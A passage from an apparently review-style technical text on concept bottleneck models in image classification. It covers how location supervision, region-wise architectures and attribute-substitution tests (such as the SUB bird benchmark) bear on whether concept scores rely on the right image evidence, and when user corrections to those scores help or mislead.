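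The zone losses also apply to every concept in every image, even when the concept is absent. A network could therefore largely satisfy them by finding the lesion and highlighting it on every map in the first group. Since shape, margin and brightness pattern share a zone, the position of the activation can't show whether the network distinguishes them by the right features.

Tonmoy and colleagues tested how much the quality of the outlines matters by shrinking those used in training and scoring the maps against the originals. Even with the smallest outlines, the share of activation in the lesion zone was 0.841, higher than with the full outlines. Diagnostic performance was less consistent, with the lowest AUC, 0.853, after the mildest shrinkage. They conclude that the method tolerates moderate errors, but a shrunken outline still lies inside the lesion, and one in the wrong place might do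 more harm.

None of these measures alters the image, so they can't establish whether the scores depend on the lesion. Tonmoy and colleagues acknowledge that activation in the right zone is no substitute for a correct concept and call for testing the two separately. Akter and colleagues' brain-scan experiment supports this concern, as it improved the position of Grad-CAM peaks without a consistent gain in faithfulness. Kazmierczak and colleagues also say that accurate object outlines aren't enough to make a CBM reliable.

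Location information may also bypass the concept predictor. *Concept-Grounded Reasoning with Prompt-Driven Localization for Interpretable Structured Report Generation* (2026) describes a medical system that outlines lesions automatically, without a radiologist. The outline adjusts the image features that a language model uses to write its report. A separate image encoder predicts the concepts, so the outline doesn't constrain the evidence for the concept scores.

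### Concept labels backed by detector boxes

Object detectors are a cheaper source of locations. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) builds a CBM much like a label-free one but takes the concept labels from Grounding DINO's boxes. For each training image, the detector looks only for concepts that a language model listed for the image's class, and only boxes with confidence above 0.15 count. The concept layer then learns these labels with the usual yes-or-no concept loss.

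Most of the location information is lost at this stage. The labels record that the detector found a grey tail but not where, and the concept layer receives one set of features for the whole image. The labels also depend on the species. If "white underparts" isn't on the list for the black tern, a black tern with a white belly gets the label "absent" even when its belly is in full view.

The boxes are used directly in training through cropping. With some probability, the procedure crops an image to one box and labels only that box's concept as "present". A crop around the tail removes the head, so the concept layer could learn to use features of the tail. Srivastava and colleagues measured the effect of cropping only on species accuracy, which was 75.7% without cropping, 75.8% when they cropped a fifth of the images and 72.3% when they cropped all of them.

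They also checked the detector's labels against CUB's. At a threshold of 0.15, recall was 97% and precision 72%, so more than a quarter of the concepts it reported were absent according to CUB. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered recall from 99% to 87% but left precision at about 71%, so the detector's confidence was of little use for removing false detections. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) cautions that CUB's own labels are too noisy for such figures to measure absolute quality.

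*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* reports a much higher precision, above 90%, for the same detector on CUB. This may be because the detector looked only for concepts on the correct species' list, so it could hardly report one that the list marks as absent. High precision would then be weak evidence that it had found the relevant part.

The main results are species accuracies when the label predictor may use only five concepts per species on average. Srivastava and colleagues introduced this limit because a label predictor with enough concepts can do well even if the concepts are random. The table gives results on CUB with two backbones.

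| Concept layer | CLIP backbone | Backbone trained on CUB species |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% |

VLG-CBM is the most accurate, but with a backbone that already recognises the species, random concepts come within seven points of it and beat the label-free CBM. Species accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the concepts match their names, even under the five-concept limit.

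Another test placed CUB's birds on new backgrounds. On the original photographs, VLG-CBM named the species correctly for 75.8% of the birds, and an ordinary classifier built on the same backbone did so for 76.7%. On the new backgrounds, both scored 69.8%. The detector's labels therefore did little or nothing to reduce the loss of accuracy when the background changed. The test didn't examine the concept scores.

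Srivastava and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare the five concepts that contributed most to VLG-CBM's prediction with those from other models. VLG-CBM scored 3.33 against the label-free CBM, on a scale where 3 means equally reasonable and 5 strongly favours VLG-CBM. These ratings measure whether an explanation suits the photograph, so a "grey tail" score that came from the head would look just as reasonable if the bird had a grey tail.

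Jeon and colleagues tested this more directly and found that VLG-CBM was no better than the label-free CBM at using evidence from the right location. Its scores kept slightly more of their value when a box covered the relevant part, and its maps highlighted that part less often. Training with bounding boxes can therefore improve concept labels without making the scores depend on what is inside the boxes.

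### The cost of marking regions

Labelling locations by hand can take a lot of work. In CUB, five workers judged each of 15 parts in every photograph, almost 900,000 judgements in total, and these produced only points. Outlines take longer to draw. However, the work doesn't have to grow with the number of concepts, because many concepts describe the same part. In the breast ultrasound images, one outline serves all 16 concepts, but this treats everything inside the lesion as equally relevant.

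Marking only some of the images may be enough. In an experiment on tiny coloured images that two rules could classify equally well, Ross and colleagues made a network switch from one rule to the other by marking about 5% of the images. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 (0.2% of the total) were enough. Bird photographs offer many more than two cues, so they would probably require more marked images.

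Marking more images does not solve the problem of hidden parts. When a branch covers the tail, the class-level label may still be "grey tail". Marking every visible pixel as irrelevant then makes the penalty conflict with the label, because nothing in the image may influence the score. Leaving the image unmarked avoids this conflict but lets the network learn from the head again. Location supervision therefore works best with instance-level labels that also record whether the part is visible, so that training can skip the concept when the part is hidden.

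## Do architectures that score concepts region by region help?

An ordinary concept predictor summarises the whole image as one list of features before scoring concepts, so its "grey tail" score doesn't show which part of the image the evidence came from. Several newer designs score each concept at many places in the image and then combine the results, so a user can see which regions contributed most to a high score. On CUB, some of these designs produce maps that match the named parts much better, usually with little loss of accuracy. There is less evidence that their scores depend on the right pixels. Most of the maps are computed from features that can contain information from the whole image, and only some of the tests hide or replace part of the picture.

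### From a feature map to a concept map

The last layers of an image network produce a grid of feature vectors, often 7 by 7. If $z_p$ is the vector at position $p$ and $w_j$ holds the weights for concept $j$, the concept score, before any conversion to a probability, is

$$g_j = \operatorname{pool}_p M_j(p), \qquad M_j(p) = w_j \cdot z_p$$

Here $M_j$ is the concept map, and "pool" means taking its average or maximum. Suppose the map for "grey tail" has the value 0.9 in the cell over the tail, 0.3 in the cell over the head and 0 in the other 47 cells. The maximum is 0.9 and comes entirely from the tail cell. The average is about 0.024, and the tail cell supplies three quarters of it.

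An ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) with average pooling and a single linear layer already contains a map of each concept's scores across image regions. Newer designs add ways to make this map compact and place it on the right part of the image. Some use extra losses, while others cut the image into pieces before the network processes it.

### Part prototypes

Huang and colleagues followed ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a picture with learned examples of object parts. Their CBM learns 2,000 such examples, called prototypes, each a vector of 64 numbers. The activation of prototype $v_m$ is its best match anywhere on the grid:

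$$a_m(x) = \max_p \, \text{Sim}(z_p, v_m)$$

A linear layer turns the 2,000 activations into concept scores. To locate a concept, the model averages the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest positive weights for that concept.

This only works if the feature vector at a position describes the same position in the photograph. Huang and colleagues add two losses to encourage this. Cross-layer alignment uses an early layer, whose features depend on smaller areas of the image. If $s_p$ is the early feature at position $p$, the loss at a single scale is

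$$L_{\text{CLA}} = \sum_{p,q} \big(\text{Sim}(z_p, z_q) - \text{Sim}(s_p, s_q)\big)^2$$

Two places in an image that have similar features in the early layer should also have similar features in the last layer. Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the image $x$ with a transformation $T$ and penalises the difference between the feature map of the transformed image, $f(T(x))$, and the transformed feature map of the original, $T(f(x))$.

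A third loss, prediction alignment, addresses concepts that the model confuses because they often appear together. Someone has to sort the concepts by body part, but doesn't have to mark where the parts are. The loss computes the centre of each concept's map, then pulls the centres together for concepts that share a part and pushes them apart for concepts that don't. The maps for "grey tail" and "striped tail" should then have nearly the same centre, far from the centre of the map for "hooked bill".

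Huang and colleagues tested the result on their benchmark, where a concept passes if a box around the map's peak contains the annotated part. The table shows their published figures, averaged over eight backbones.

| Model | Concepts in the right place | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | – | 81.5% |
| Standard CBM | 18.9% | 79.3% |
| Prototypes only | 40.7% | 81.2% |
| With cross-layer alignment | 45.2% | 81.0% |
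| With prediction alignment as well | 55.2% | 81.1% |
| With all three losses | 59.1% | 81.5% |

On average, the full model is as accurate as a network without concepts. Its localisation score rose from 22.6% to 62.8% on ResNet-18 and from 11.7% to 42.4% on the transformer Swin-S. Moving from the standard CBM to the prototypes also changes the mapping method, but the later steps all use the same kind of map.

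Prediction alignment raised the score more than the other two losses, and it acts directly on the maps used for scoring. But it can't produce a good score alone, because swapping every tail map with a head map would leave the loss unchanged. Something else, presumably the concept labels, must place the tail maps on the tail. A predictor that used the eye for every concept would pass a little over 20% of the time, so scores above 60% on all five convolutional backbones show that the maps highlight several different parts.

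However, each map shows only ten of the 2,000 prototypes. Suppose the ten largest contributions together add 2.0 to the "grey tail" score, and each of the other 1,990 prototypes adds 0.002. The omitted prototypes then add almost 4.0, about twice as much as the ten shown, and they may match any part of the bird.

### Teaching the map with CLIP

Jeon and colleagues designed their locality-aware CBM to locate concepts correctly in an image without human labels. It uses regions only during training. To score a new photograph, it averages the features over the whole grid and applies one linear layer, as an ordinary CBM does.

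During training, the method cuts each photograph into 49 overlapping patches, which on CUB are 56 pixels wide. It uses CLIP to score every patch against every concept and keeps the seven highest-scoring concepts for each patch. The model learns one prototype per concept. At each position, it mixes the prototypes of the seven candidates, giving more weight to those that resemble the local features. It then averages these mixtures across positions and predicts the species from the result. The loss on this prediction trains the prototypes.

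In a small experiment, Jeon and colleagues checked that prototypes can learn their meaning this way. They arranged four handwritten digits in a square and gave each digit three candidate labels, the right one and two random ones. Most prototypes learned to match their own digit, even though the model was trained only to classify the whole square. But random candidates are easier to rule out than CLIP's mistakes, because CLIP may propose the same wrong concept for every bird of a species.

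The prototypes then guide the ordinary concept layer. Let $P_k(p)$ be the similarity between the features at position $p$ and the prototype for concept $k$, kept only where that prototype is among the best three. The locality loss compares this map with the influence $V_k(p)$ of each position on the concept score:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \sum_k D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{softmax}(V_k)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(P_k)\big)$$

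The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two maps spread their weight the same way. Jeon and colleagues compute $V_k$ from the features and the average gradient of the score. With average pooling and one linear layer, that gradient is the same at every position, so $V_k$ is the concept map $M_k$ divided by the number of cells.

They then evaluated the model with Grad-CAM, keeping the area where the map reached at least half of its maximum. For this architecture, Grad-CAM on the last feature map is $M_k$ rescaled, with negative values set to zero. The evaluation therefore measures almost exactly the map that the loss trained. The table compares a label-free CBM (left of each arrow) with the locality-aware one (right).

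| Images | Area contains the part's point | Overlap with the part's box (IoU) | Share of the box covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 65.3% → 72.4% | 28.3% → 29.7% | 37.6% → 51.2% |
| ImageNet animals | 56.9% → 82.4% | 26.3% → 28.6% | 40.8% → 70.1% |
| Cars | 38.3% → 71.6% | 18.2% → 30.4% | 26.8% → 53.2% |
| Skin diseases | 86.6% → 84.6% | 35.3% → 36.9% | 46.0% → 49.9% |

On birds and animals, the highlighted areas contain the right point more often but overlap the box hardly any better, which suggests that they became larger. An area that covers a share $r$ of the box and has an IoU of $u$ is $r/u - 1 + r$ times the size of the box. Applied to the CUB averages, this formula gives growth from about 0.7 to 1.2 times the size of the box, which would mean that the share of the highlighted area inside the box fell from about 53% to 42%. The same rough estimate shows that share falling for ImageNet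 animals but rising from 36% to 42% for cars, so cars provide the best evidence of more precise maps. In a separate test with CUB's human concept labels, the share stayed at about half.

The backbones also differed, which may explain some of the improvement. On CUB, the label-free CBM learned a single concept layer on a frozen network that already classified the species, while Jeon and colleagues trained their whole network from general-purpose weights. Their model named 75.2% of the birds correctly, compared with 78.3% for the same type of network without concepts.

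### Shrinking the map around its peak

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, make concept maps compact without CLIP patches or part groups. Their model finds the highest point $p^*_j$ of each concept map and multiplies the map by a Gaussian mask centred there:

$$m_j(p) = e^{-\|p - p^*_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The mask reduces a cell at a distance of $2\sigma$ to about 14% of its value. It starts wide and shrinks during training, and the concept score is the average of the masked map. A further loss penalises the difference between the map before and after masking, so the network learns to produce compact maps itself.

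On CUB, the model identified 76.1% of the birds correctly, against 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet. Wan and colleagues measured localisation error by comparing each map with a copy masked around the annotated part. This error fell from 6.892 to 0.959. Total activation also fell, from 3.902 to 2.604, and smaller values tend to lower the error wherever the peak is. But shrinking every value by a third would reduce even a squared error by only a little over half, and the error fell by 86%, so the maps probably did move closer to the parts.

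However, the mask doesn't tie a concept to the part it describes. If the map for "grey tail" peaks on the head, the mask keeps the head and suppresses any evidence from the tail. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail on fine-grained data or where correlations are misleading, and that it doesn't suit concepts such as the background.

### Adding a whole-image summary

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds concept maps with a 1×1 convolution, a small linear layer applied separately to each position, which in a vision transformer is an image patch. The model also compares the network's summary of the whole image with each concept. Cross-attention, which uses one set of values to weight the elements of another, then combines the maps and the summary into the concept scores.

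The loss has terms for the class and the concepts, plus an entropy term on the maps. Zhang and colleagues define the entropy term at each position, and it is low when a few concepts dominate there. It therefore discourages a patch of tail from supporting every concept, but it doesn't directly limit how many patches support "grey tail". Setting its weight too high made the maps so sparse that the model learned poorly.

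They tested the model on RIVAL-10, about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with outlines for 18 attributes such as "horn" and "tail". The table compares it with a post-hoc CBM and with CSS, the model from *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*. All three use the same type of vision transformer.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Overlap with the outline (IoU) | Share of the highlighted area inside the outline |
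|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 40.0% | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| CSS | 85.7% | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| SL-CBM | 90.2% | 16.2% | 44.6% |

A larger share of SL-CBM's highlighted area fell inside the outline, though still less than half. But CSS's highlighted area overlapped the outline slightly better, probably because SL-CBM highlights smaller areas that miss more of the concept. The comparison favours SL-CBM because its maps come from the model itself, while the other two models' maps come from Grad-CAM, which Zhang and colleagues consider unreliable on these transformers.

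A more basic problem is that the concept score depends on a summary of the whole image as well as the map. If the summary indicates a species with a grey tail, it can help raise the "grey tail" score whatever the map shows.

### Cutting up the image before scoring it

A network can't use pixels that it never receives. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *From Segments to Concepts*, apply this idea with SEG-MIL-CBM, which processes an image in several steps:

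1. CLIP picks the concepts that best fit the whole photograph.
2. Grounding DINO draws boxes for these concepts, and SAM, a segmentation model, turns each box into a precise outline.
3. A backbone computes features for each masked segment, and a linear layer turns the features of segment $i$ into a vector of concept values $c_i$.
4. An attention module gives each segment a weight $\alpha_i$, and the weights add up to 1.

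The concept scores for the image are the weighted sum

$$\bar{c} = \sum_i \alpha_i c_i$$

from which a classifier predicts the label. Training combines the classification loss with a smaller loss that makes each $c_i$ similar to the scores from CLIP. The published algorithm computes these scores on the whole photograph, so a segment that shows only the head may learn to reproduce a tail score that CLIP assigned to the entire bird.

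Each segment has a single weight that applies to all concepts, so every segment contributes to every concept score. Suppose the head has a weight of 0.6 and a "grey tail" value of 0.5, while the tail has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0.9. The head then adds 0.30 to the "grey tail" score and the tail only 0.09. A user can see in the calculation that the head contributed more than the tail, an advantage over an ordinary CBM, but the design doesn't prevent this from happening.

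Eisenberg and colleagues report no measure of whether the concepts come from the right segments. Their main test is Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes CUB's birds onto photographs of land or water so that the background usually matches the type of bird. On the worst combination of bird and background, SEG-MIL-CBM was 85.5% accurate, compared with 54.6% for a label-free CBM and 60.0% for an ordinary classifier. Its average accuracy was 90.3%, below the ordinary classifier's 97.3%.

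The model's labels therefore depend less on the background. The attention module may be only partly responsible, because the preparation already discards any segment that covers more than half the picture, which would often be the background. The test also can't show whether a "grey tail" score comes from the tail or the head, since both are on the bird.

Segments can also come from the wrong object. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (2026) points out that "head: streamlined front profile" could fit either a fish or a person in the same photograph. Its Object-Aware CBM describes every concept as a part with an attribute. It also clusters image regions into objects, without using class labels, so that it can suppress evidence from the other objects. This addresses confusion between a fish and the angler holding it, but not between a bird's head and tail, which belong to the same object.

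Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, go further in making the evidence open to inspection. A segmentation model extracts several image parts by masking everything else. For each part $x_i$, the model computes a probability $q(j \mid x_i)$ for every prototype $j$, based on similarity. Each prototype has a fixed probability $\pi_{jk}$ of showing concept $k$, so

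$$P(c_{ik} = 1 \mid x_i) = \sum_j q(j \mid x_i)\, \pi_{jk}$$

Say a tail matches one prototype with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the two prototypes show "grey tail" with probabilities 0.95 and 0.10. The score for "grey tail" is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, which the model rounds to "present" before predicting the label.

Each prototype also has a picture. To stop a prototype from carrying information that its picture lacks, the model turns the prototype into an image and recomputes its features from that image. Halfway through training, it replaces each prototype with the most similar image part from the training set. Users can therefore look through a table of pictures and their concepts. If the row for a bird's head lists "grey tail", they can correct the entry or delete the prototype, which changes every later prediction that relies on it.

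Masking guarantees that the part's features don't use the hidden pixels. But the segmentation model still receives the whole photograph, so the part it selects and the shape of the mask could pass on some information from outside the part.

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* fixes in advance which body part each concept may use. The network has a separate feature vector, or token, for each part. It computes the wing-colour score from the wing token alone, and training cannot change this. However, if the wing token contains information from the rest of the image, the score can still depend on pixels outside the wing.

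### The designs side by side

The accuracy costs in the table are relative to a similar model without concepts, where the sources give one.

| Design | Source of location information | Locality | Accuracy cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Concepts sorted by part, early features, flipped and rotated images | Encouraged | None on average on CUB | Position of the peak; hiding the named part |
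| Jeon and colleagues | CLIP scores for patches | Encouraged during training | 3.0 points on CUB | Grad-CAM area; hiding the named part |
| Wan and colleagues | The map's own peak | Encouraged | 0.6 points on CUB | Distance of the map from the annotated part |
| Zhang and colleagues | Concept labels for the whole image | Encouraged, but scores also use a whole-image summary | More accurate than two other CBMs | Overlap with outlines; keeping only the highlighted area |
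| Eisenberg and colleagues | CLIP, a detector and a segmentation model | Exact for each segment, but not for each concept | 3.6 points on CUB | Label accuracy on mismatched backgrounds |
| *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* | Part descriptions and clustering into objects | Encouraged | Described as competitive | Two datasets with annotated parts |
| Colamonaco and colleagues | A segmentation model | Exact for each extracted part | Described as similar to other CBMs | Inspection of the prototypes |

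### Maps that look local but aren't

The strict designs are the exceptions. In most of the others, the formula for the concept map should really be

$$M_j(p) = w_j \cdot z_p(x)$$

because the feature at position $p$ can depend on the whole image $x$, whether through a large receptive field or through a transformer's mixing of patches. A high value over the tail then shows where the network stored the evidence, which may not be where it found it.

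The alignment losses of Huang and colleagues reduce this problem at best. Cross-layer alignment compares only the similarities between positions. Suppose a network rotates all the feature vectors of a photograph by the same angle in feature space, with a different angle for each species. The rotation preserves the similarities, so the loss doesn't change. Cross-image alignment doesn't penalise the rotation either, because a flipped photograph shows the same species and gets the same rotation. But the rotated features match different prototypes, so the prototype that fires over the tail can depend on a species that the network recognised from the head. Real networks are unlikely to do exactly this, but the example shows that features can satisfy both losses perfectly and still carry information about the whole bird to every position.

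One could test whether a concept map's value over the tail depends on other parts of the bird by replacing those parts and checking whether the value changes. If it does, the value's location on the map is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. The test is unnecessary if each cell's receptive field is limited to a small patch, because distant pixels then cannot affect that cell.

### Which designs pass a test that removes evidence?

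Good scores on a map are weak evidence that a model detects concepts from the right parts of the image if training shaped that same map, as in the designs of Huang, Jeon, Wan and their colleagues. Changing the image is a more informative test, and a few groups did this.

For each of ten groups of concepts, Huang and colleagues blacked out the relevant part of the photographs. On intact photographs, their prototype model predicted concepts about as accurately with the three alignment losses as without them. When the relevant part was blacked out, the accuracy of the model trained with the losses fell considerably. This supports their claim that more of its concepts depend on the right region. But the experiment didn't compare this with blacking out other regions, so the losses might also have made the model more sensitive to any black patch.

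The deletion test of Jeon and colleagues also lacks a control mask. On skin diseases, their model kept 66% of its concept score after the deletion, compared with 81% for the label-free CBM. This gap was larger than the one on CUB, but some of it may again reflect sensitivity to any black box placed on the image.

Zhang and colleagues did the reverse and kept only what the map highlighted. One of their measures, average gain, is how much this raises the predicted probability. They trust it most because a map that highlights everything can't do well on it. SL-CBM's average gain was 13.4% on RIVAL-10 and 10.6% on CUB, compared with 10.5% and 9.0% for CSS. However, they define their measures by the probability of the class, even for concept maps. A map for "horn" can therefore do well by keeping enough of a goat to identify it, even if the "horn" score doesn't come from the horn.

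They also found that correcting concepts on CUB improved SL-CBM's predictions but worsened those of the other two models. They attribute this to SL-CBM's better locality, but SL-CBM also predicted the concepts more accurately to begin with (83.7%, compared with 69.4% and 59.2%), which could be another reason.

### Exact locality and the wrong part

Even a score that provably comes from one small region can come from the wrong region. For example, the patch-based model of Saralajew and colleagues often scored concepts for the body and wings from a patch on the head. Eisenberg and colleagues' model could also use the wrong segment, because masking doesn't determine which segment it uses to score "grey tail".

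Preventing a model from predicting one part from another requires both a strict crop of the image and a fixed link between each concept and its part. The model in *What You See Is What You Certify* that predicted every part of a computer-generated bird from its own crop had both, and it showed almost no tendency to predict one part from another. Such a model needs a reliable part finder, because errors in locating the parts become errors in the concepts. If the part finder mistakes a wing tip for the tail, the "grey tail" score will depend on the wing.

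The link also can't ensure that the predictor uses the right property of the part, such as the tail's colour rather than its shape. When a branch hides the tail, there is no correct crop to score, so a strict design must also be able to leave the concept unscored.

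## What does a correct concept score entitle a user to conclude?

Suppose a CBM gives a photograph a "grey tail" score of 0.95, and the bird does have a grey tail. A user might conclude only that the score matches the label, or might also expect the model to respond sensibly when someone corrects a score. High concept accuracy supports only the first conclusion. Even the intermediate conclusion, that the score reflects the tail in the picture, may be wrong, because tests with generated birds suggest that many CBMs often report the attributes a species usually has instead of those shown.

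### Four claims and the evidence for each

A user could take a correct score to support any of these claims:

1. The score matches the concept's label on familiar data.
2. The concept is visible in this image.
3. The score would change if the concept changed.
4. Correcting the score would affect the prediction as a person expects.

Concept accuracy on held-out images is evidence that scores match their labels, but it can overstate how reliable a single high score is. Suppose accuracy is 97%, a tenth of the labels are "present", and half of the errors are false alarms. Out of 1,000 predictions, the model gives high scores to 85 of the 100 present concepts and to 15 absent ones, so a high score matches its label only 85% of the time.

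Checking whether a concept is visible requires labels that describe each photograph. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) compared CUB's class-level labels with its per-photograph labels for 17 attributes. When the class-level label was "present", the worker who looked at the photograph had recorded the attribute only 57.5% of the time. Agreement over all image-concept pairs was 82%, but most of those pairs involve absent concepts. Workers miss some visible attributes, but a model that reproduced the class-level labels perfectly would still often report attributes that the photograph doesn't show.

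Testing the third claim requires pairs of images that differ only in the concept, such as a bird with a grey tail and the same bird with a brown one. Masking is a weaker test because it removes the tail instead of changing its colour.

The fourth claim also depends on the label predictor. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes the predicted value inside the model, not the concept in the world. A "grey tail" score could follow the tail perfectly even if the label predictor does not use that score. An intervention can also work when the score was based on the animal's head, because the corrected value replaces the concept predictor's output. Evidence for the third claim is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for the fourth.

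Koh and colleagues argue that interventions would be valid for a model that predicted concepts perfectly on all possible inputs, but a test set contains only some of those inputs, usually with the same correlations as the training set.

### Birds with an attribute their species lacks

Bader and colleagues created SUB (Substitutions on Caltech-UCSD Birds) to break these correlations one attribute at a time. It consists of 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 CUB species, each with an attribute that its species lacks. Given a blue jay with a yellow crown, a CBM that detects crown colour should predict a yellow crown, not a blue one. In this example, the CBM instead predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay.

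Image generators often respond to such requests with an ordinary blue jay. They start from random noise and, at each step, estimate the noise and remove some of it. To get the yellow crown, Bader and colleagues generate two pictures from the same noise, one of the jay, which they keep, and one of a bird on which a yellow crown looks natural. At each step, they average the two noise estimates where these are most similar. The averaged area covers the whole picture at first and gradually shrinks, so the pictures start out alike and finish separately.

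Bader and colleagues chose species for which a separate classifier correctly named all 20 trial pictures, and 45 attributes that a vision–language model could identify reliably in CUB. They generated 500 pictures for each pair of species and attribute and kept the 50 with the model's highest confidence scores for the new attribute. After people checked samples, 32 attributes and 768 pairs remained. For the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112 concepts, people judged 98.9% of the labels correct.

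The table shows how often each model predicted the new attribute and how often it still predicted the one it replaced. The last column gives the model's agreement with class-level labels on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Training labels | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old one | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
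| Separate network for each concept | Class-level | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | Class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Independent CBM | Instance-level | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM | Instance-level | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

Every model found the new attribute in fewer than half of the pictures, while people found it in 94%. Bader and colleagues point out that the models did worse than random guessing, which would score 50%. That baseline is too high for models that have learned to call most concepts absent. A model that always answered "absent" would score 0% in both the third and fourth columns, and the separate networks scored close to that.

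Comparing the third and fourth columns is more informative. The two CBMs trained on class-level labels predicted the removed attribute more often than the one in the picture. One would expect this from a model that recognises the species and then predicts the concepts associated with it. The CBMs trained on instance-level labels predicted the removed attribute less often but were no better at detecting the new one.

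The CEM predicted the new attribute much more often than the old one, so its scores respond to what the picture shows. This is surprising because hiding the named part barely affected the CEMs in earlier occlusion tests. However, this CEM matched only 81% of CUB's class-level labels, compared with about 95% for the one that Saralajew and colleagues tested, so the two may have learned quite different things.

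Some of the failures may have occurred because the pictures were generated. The comparison doesn't include generated birds with their usual attributes, which would show how well the models detect concepts in generated pictures. But a general weakness on such pictures wouldn't easily explain why the CBMs still predicted the old attribute in almost half of them.

Bader and colleagues also had CLIP and similar vision–language models choose one attribute from each group, such as one crown colour. The best model, EVA-CLIP, chose the new attribute in 46.8% of cases, compared with 9.3% for chance and 92.4% for people. The models chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, two to three times as often as chance. They respond to the change more than the class-level CBMs do, but the species still influences their answers.

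When Koh and colleagues put birds on unfamiliar backgrounds, their CBMs misidentified fewer of them than an ordinary classifier did. Newer work suggests that this advantage isn't general. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared a post-hoc CBM with an ordinary classifier on CUB and RIVAL-10 under geometric changes and changes to concepts. The bottleneck changed which alterations the model was sensitive to, but didn't consistently make it more robust.

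### How a true correction can mislead

Suppose species A has "curved beak" on its class-level list and species B doesn't. The lists record only the majority, and the beak looks curved in 80% of photographs of A and 40% of photographs of B. The concept predictor has learned to recognise the two species by their heads, so it scores "curved beak" at about 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, whatever the beak looks like. The label predictor learns from these scores that a high value almost always means A. If $s$ is the score for "curved beak" and $w$ is the score for "white wing bar", which is typical of B, it might learn

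$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 6\,(s - 0.5) - 4\,(w - 0.5)$$

A user now uploads a photograph of a bird from species B with a white wing bar ($w = 0.9$) and a curved beak. The concept predictor recognises the head and outputs $s = 0.05$. The log-odds are −2.7 − 1.6 = −4.3, so the model gives A a probability of about 1% and correctly predicts B. The user sees the curved beak and changes $s$ to 1. The log-odds become 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 and the probability of A rises to 80%, so an accurate correction to the concept makes the model's prediction wrong.

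The user would have expected a much smaller effect. Curved beaks are twice as common in photographs of A as in photographs of B, so seeing one should double the odds of A. The wing bar alone gives odds of about 0.2, and doubling them gives 0.4, or a probability of 29%, so the model should still have predicted B.

Saralajew and colleagues use the same concept to argue that interventions can fail in this way, but they don't test any interventions.

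Training the label predictor independently wouldn't solve the problem if it used class-level labels. On the species lists, "curved beak" separates A from B perfectly, so the label predictor would again give it too much weight. With accurate labels for each photograph, it could learn that a curved beak only doubles the odds. The correction would then work even if the concept predictor still relied on the head.

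The closest experimental evidence comes from *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. It gives a real example, black terns with white underparts, in which correcting a concept to its true value can lead to the wrong species. Setting the concepts of hidden parts to 0 also made predictions worse. These results confirm that well-meant corrections can do harm, but neither experiment varied where the concept scores came from, so they don't show how much of the harm is due to scores based on the wrong evidence.

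Many intervention tests on CUB would not reveal the problem because they replace a score with the value on the species list. In the example, they would "correct" the curved-beak score to 0, which helps the model by revealing the species. If accuracy rises after such interventions, that is weak evidence that a user's own observations would help. Koh and colleagues' results on knee x-rays are better evidence because the corrected values describe the individual knee.

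Average accuracy can also hide new errors caused by interventions. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore counts both the errors an intervention corrects and the new ones it causes. In one example, the researchers changed how strongly a concept counted towards "barbershop" and "barber chair". Of 100 predictions, this corrected five and made two correct ones wrong. They also repeated their interventions with the concept labels shuffled, keeping the number of present concepts in each image the same. If shuffled labels helped as much as the correct ones, the improvement couldn't come from the meaning of the concepts.

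### Does the wrong evidence make an explanation vacuous?

Raman and colleagues argue that a concept score says nothing useful about a model's reasoning if it comes from the wrong features. Their argument has four premises:

1. A CBM explains a label by pointing to its concept scores.
2. This explanation is informative only if a score reflects the presence of its concept.
3. Features outside a concept's local region have no effect on whether the concept is present, so a score that relies on them may reflect something else.
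4. Many concept predictors rely on such features.

They conclude that explanations based on these scores are vacuous. Even a predictor that was right about every photograph would give a poor explanation if it used the head to detect a grey tail.

The fourth premise has good support, although the masking results mostly show that the named part rarely has to be visible, not that the predictor never uses it. The third premise is true as a claim about causes, since repainting a bird's head doesn't change its tail. But the head can still be evidence about the tail, because it helps identify the species.

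The second premise is too strong. From a "grey tail" score that is based on the head, a user can still infer that the bird resembles species with grey tails. This is informative and may be true even when the tail is out of view. The user would be wrong to read the score as a measurement of the tail. Such scores are better described as mislabelled than as vacuous.

A CBM's explanations are vacuous if it infers the concepts from the species. If the model predicts black wings only because it has recognised a crow, then explaining that the bird is a crow because it has black wings is circular, and the concepts give a user who doubts the species no independent evidence for it.

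### Context as evidence

One reply is that good observers also use context. If a branch hides a bird's tail, a birder can infer the tail's colour from the rest of the bird. Raman and colleagues accept that a model has to do the same, using evidence such as the colour of the chest.

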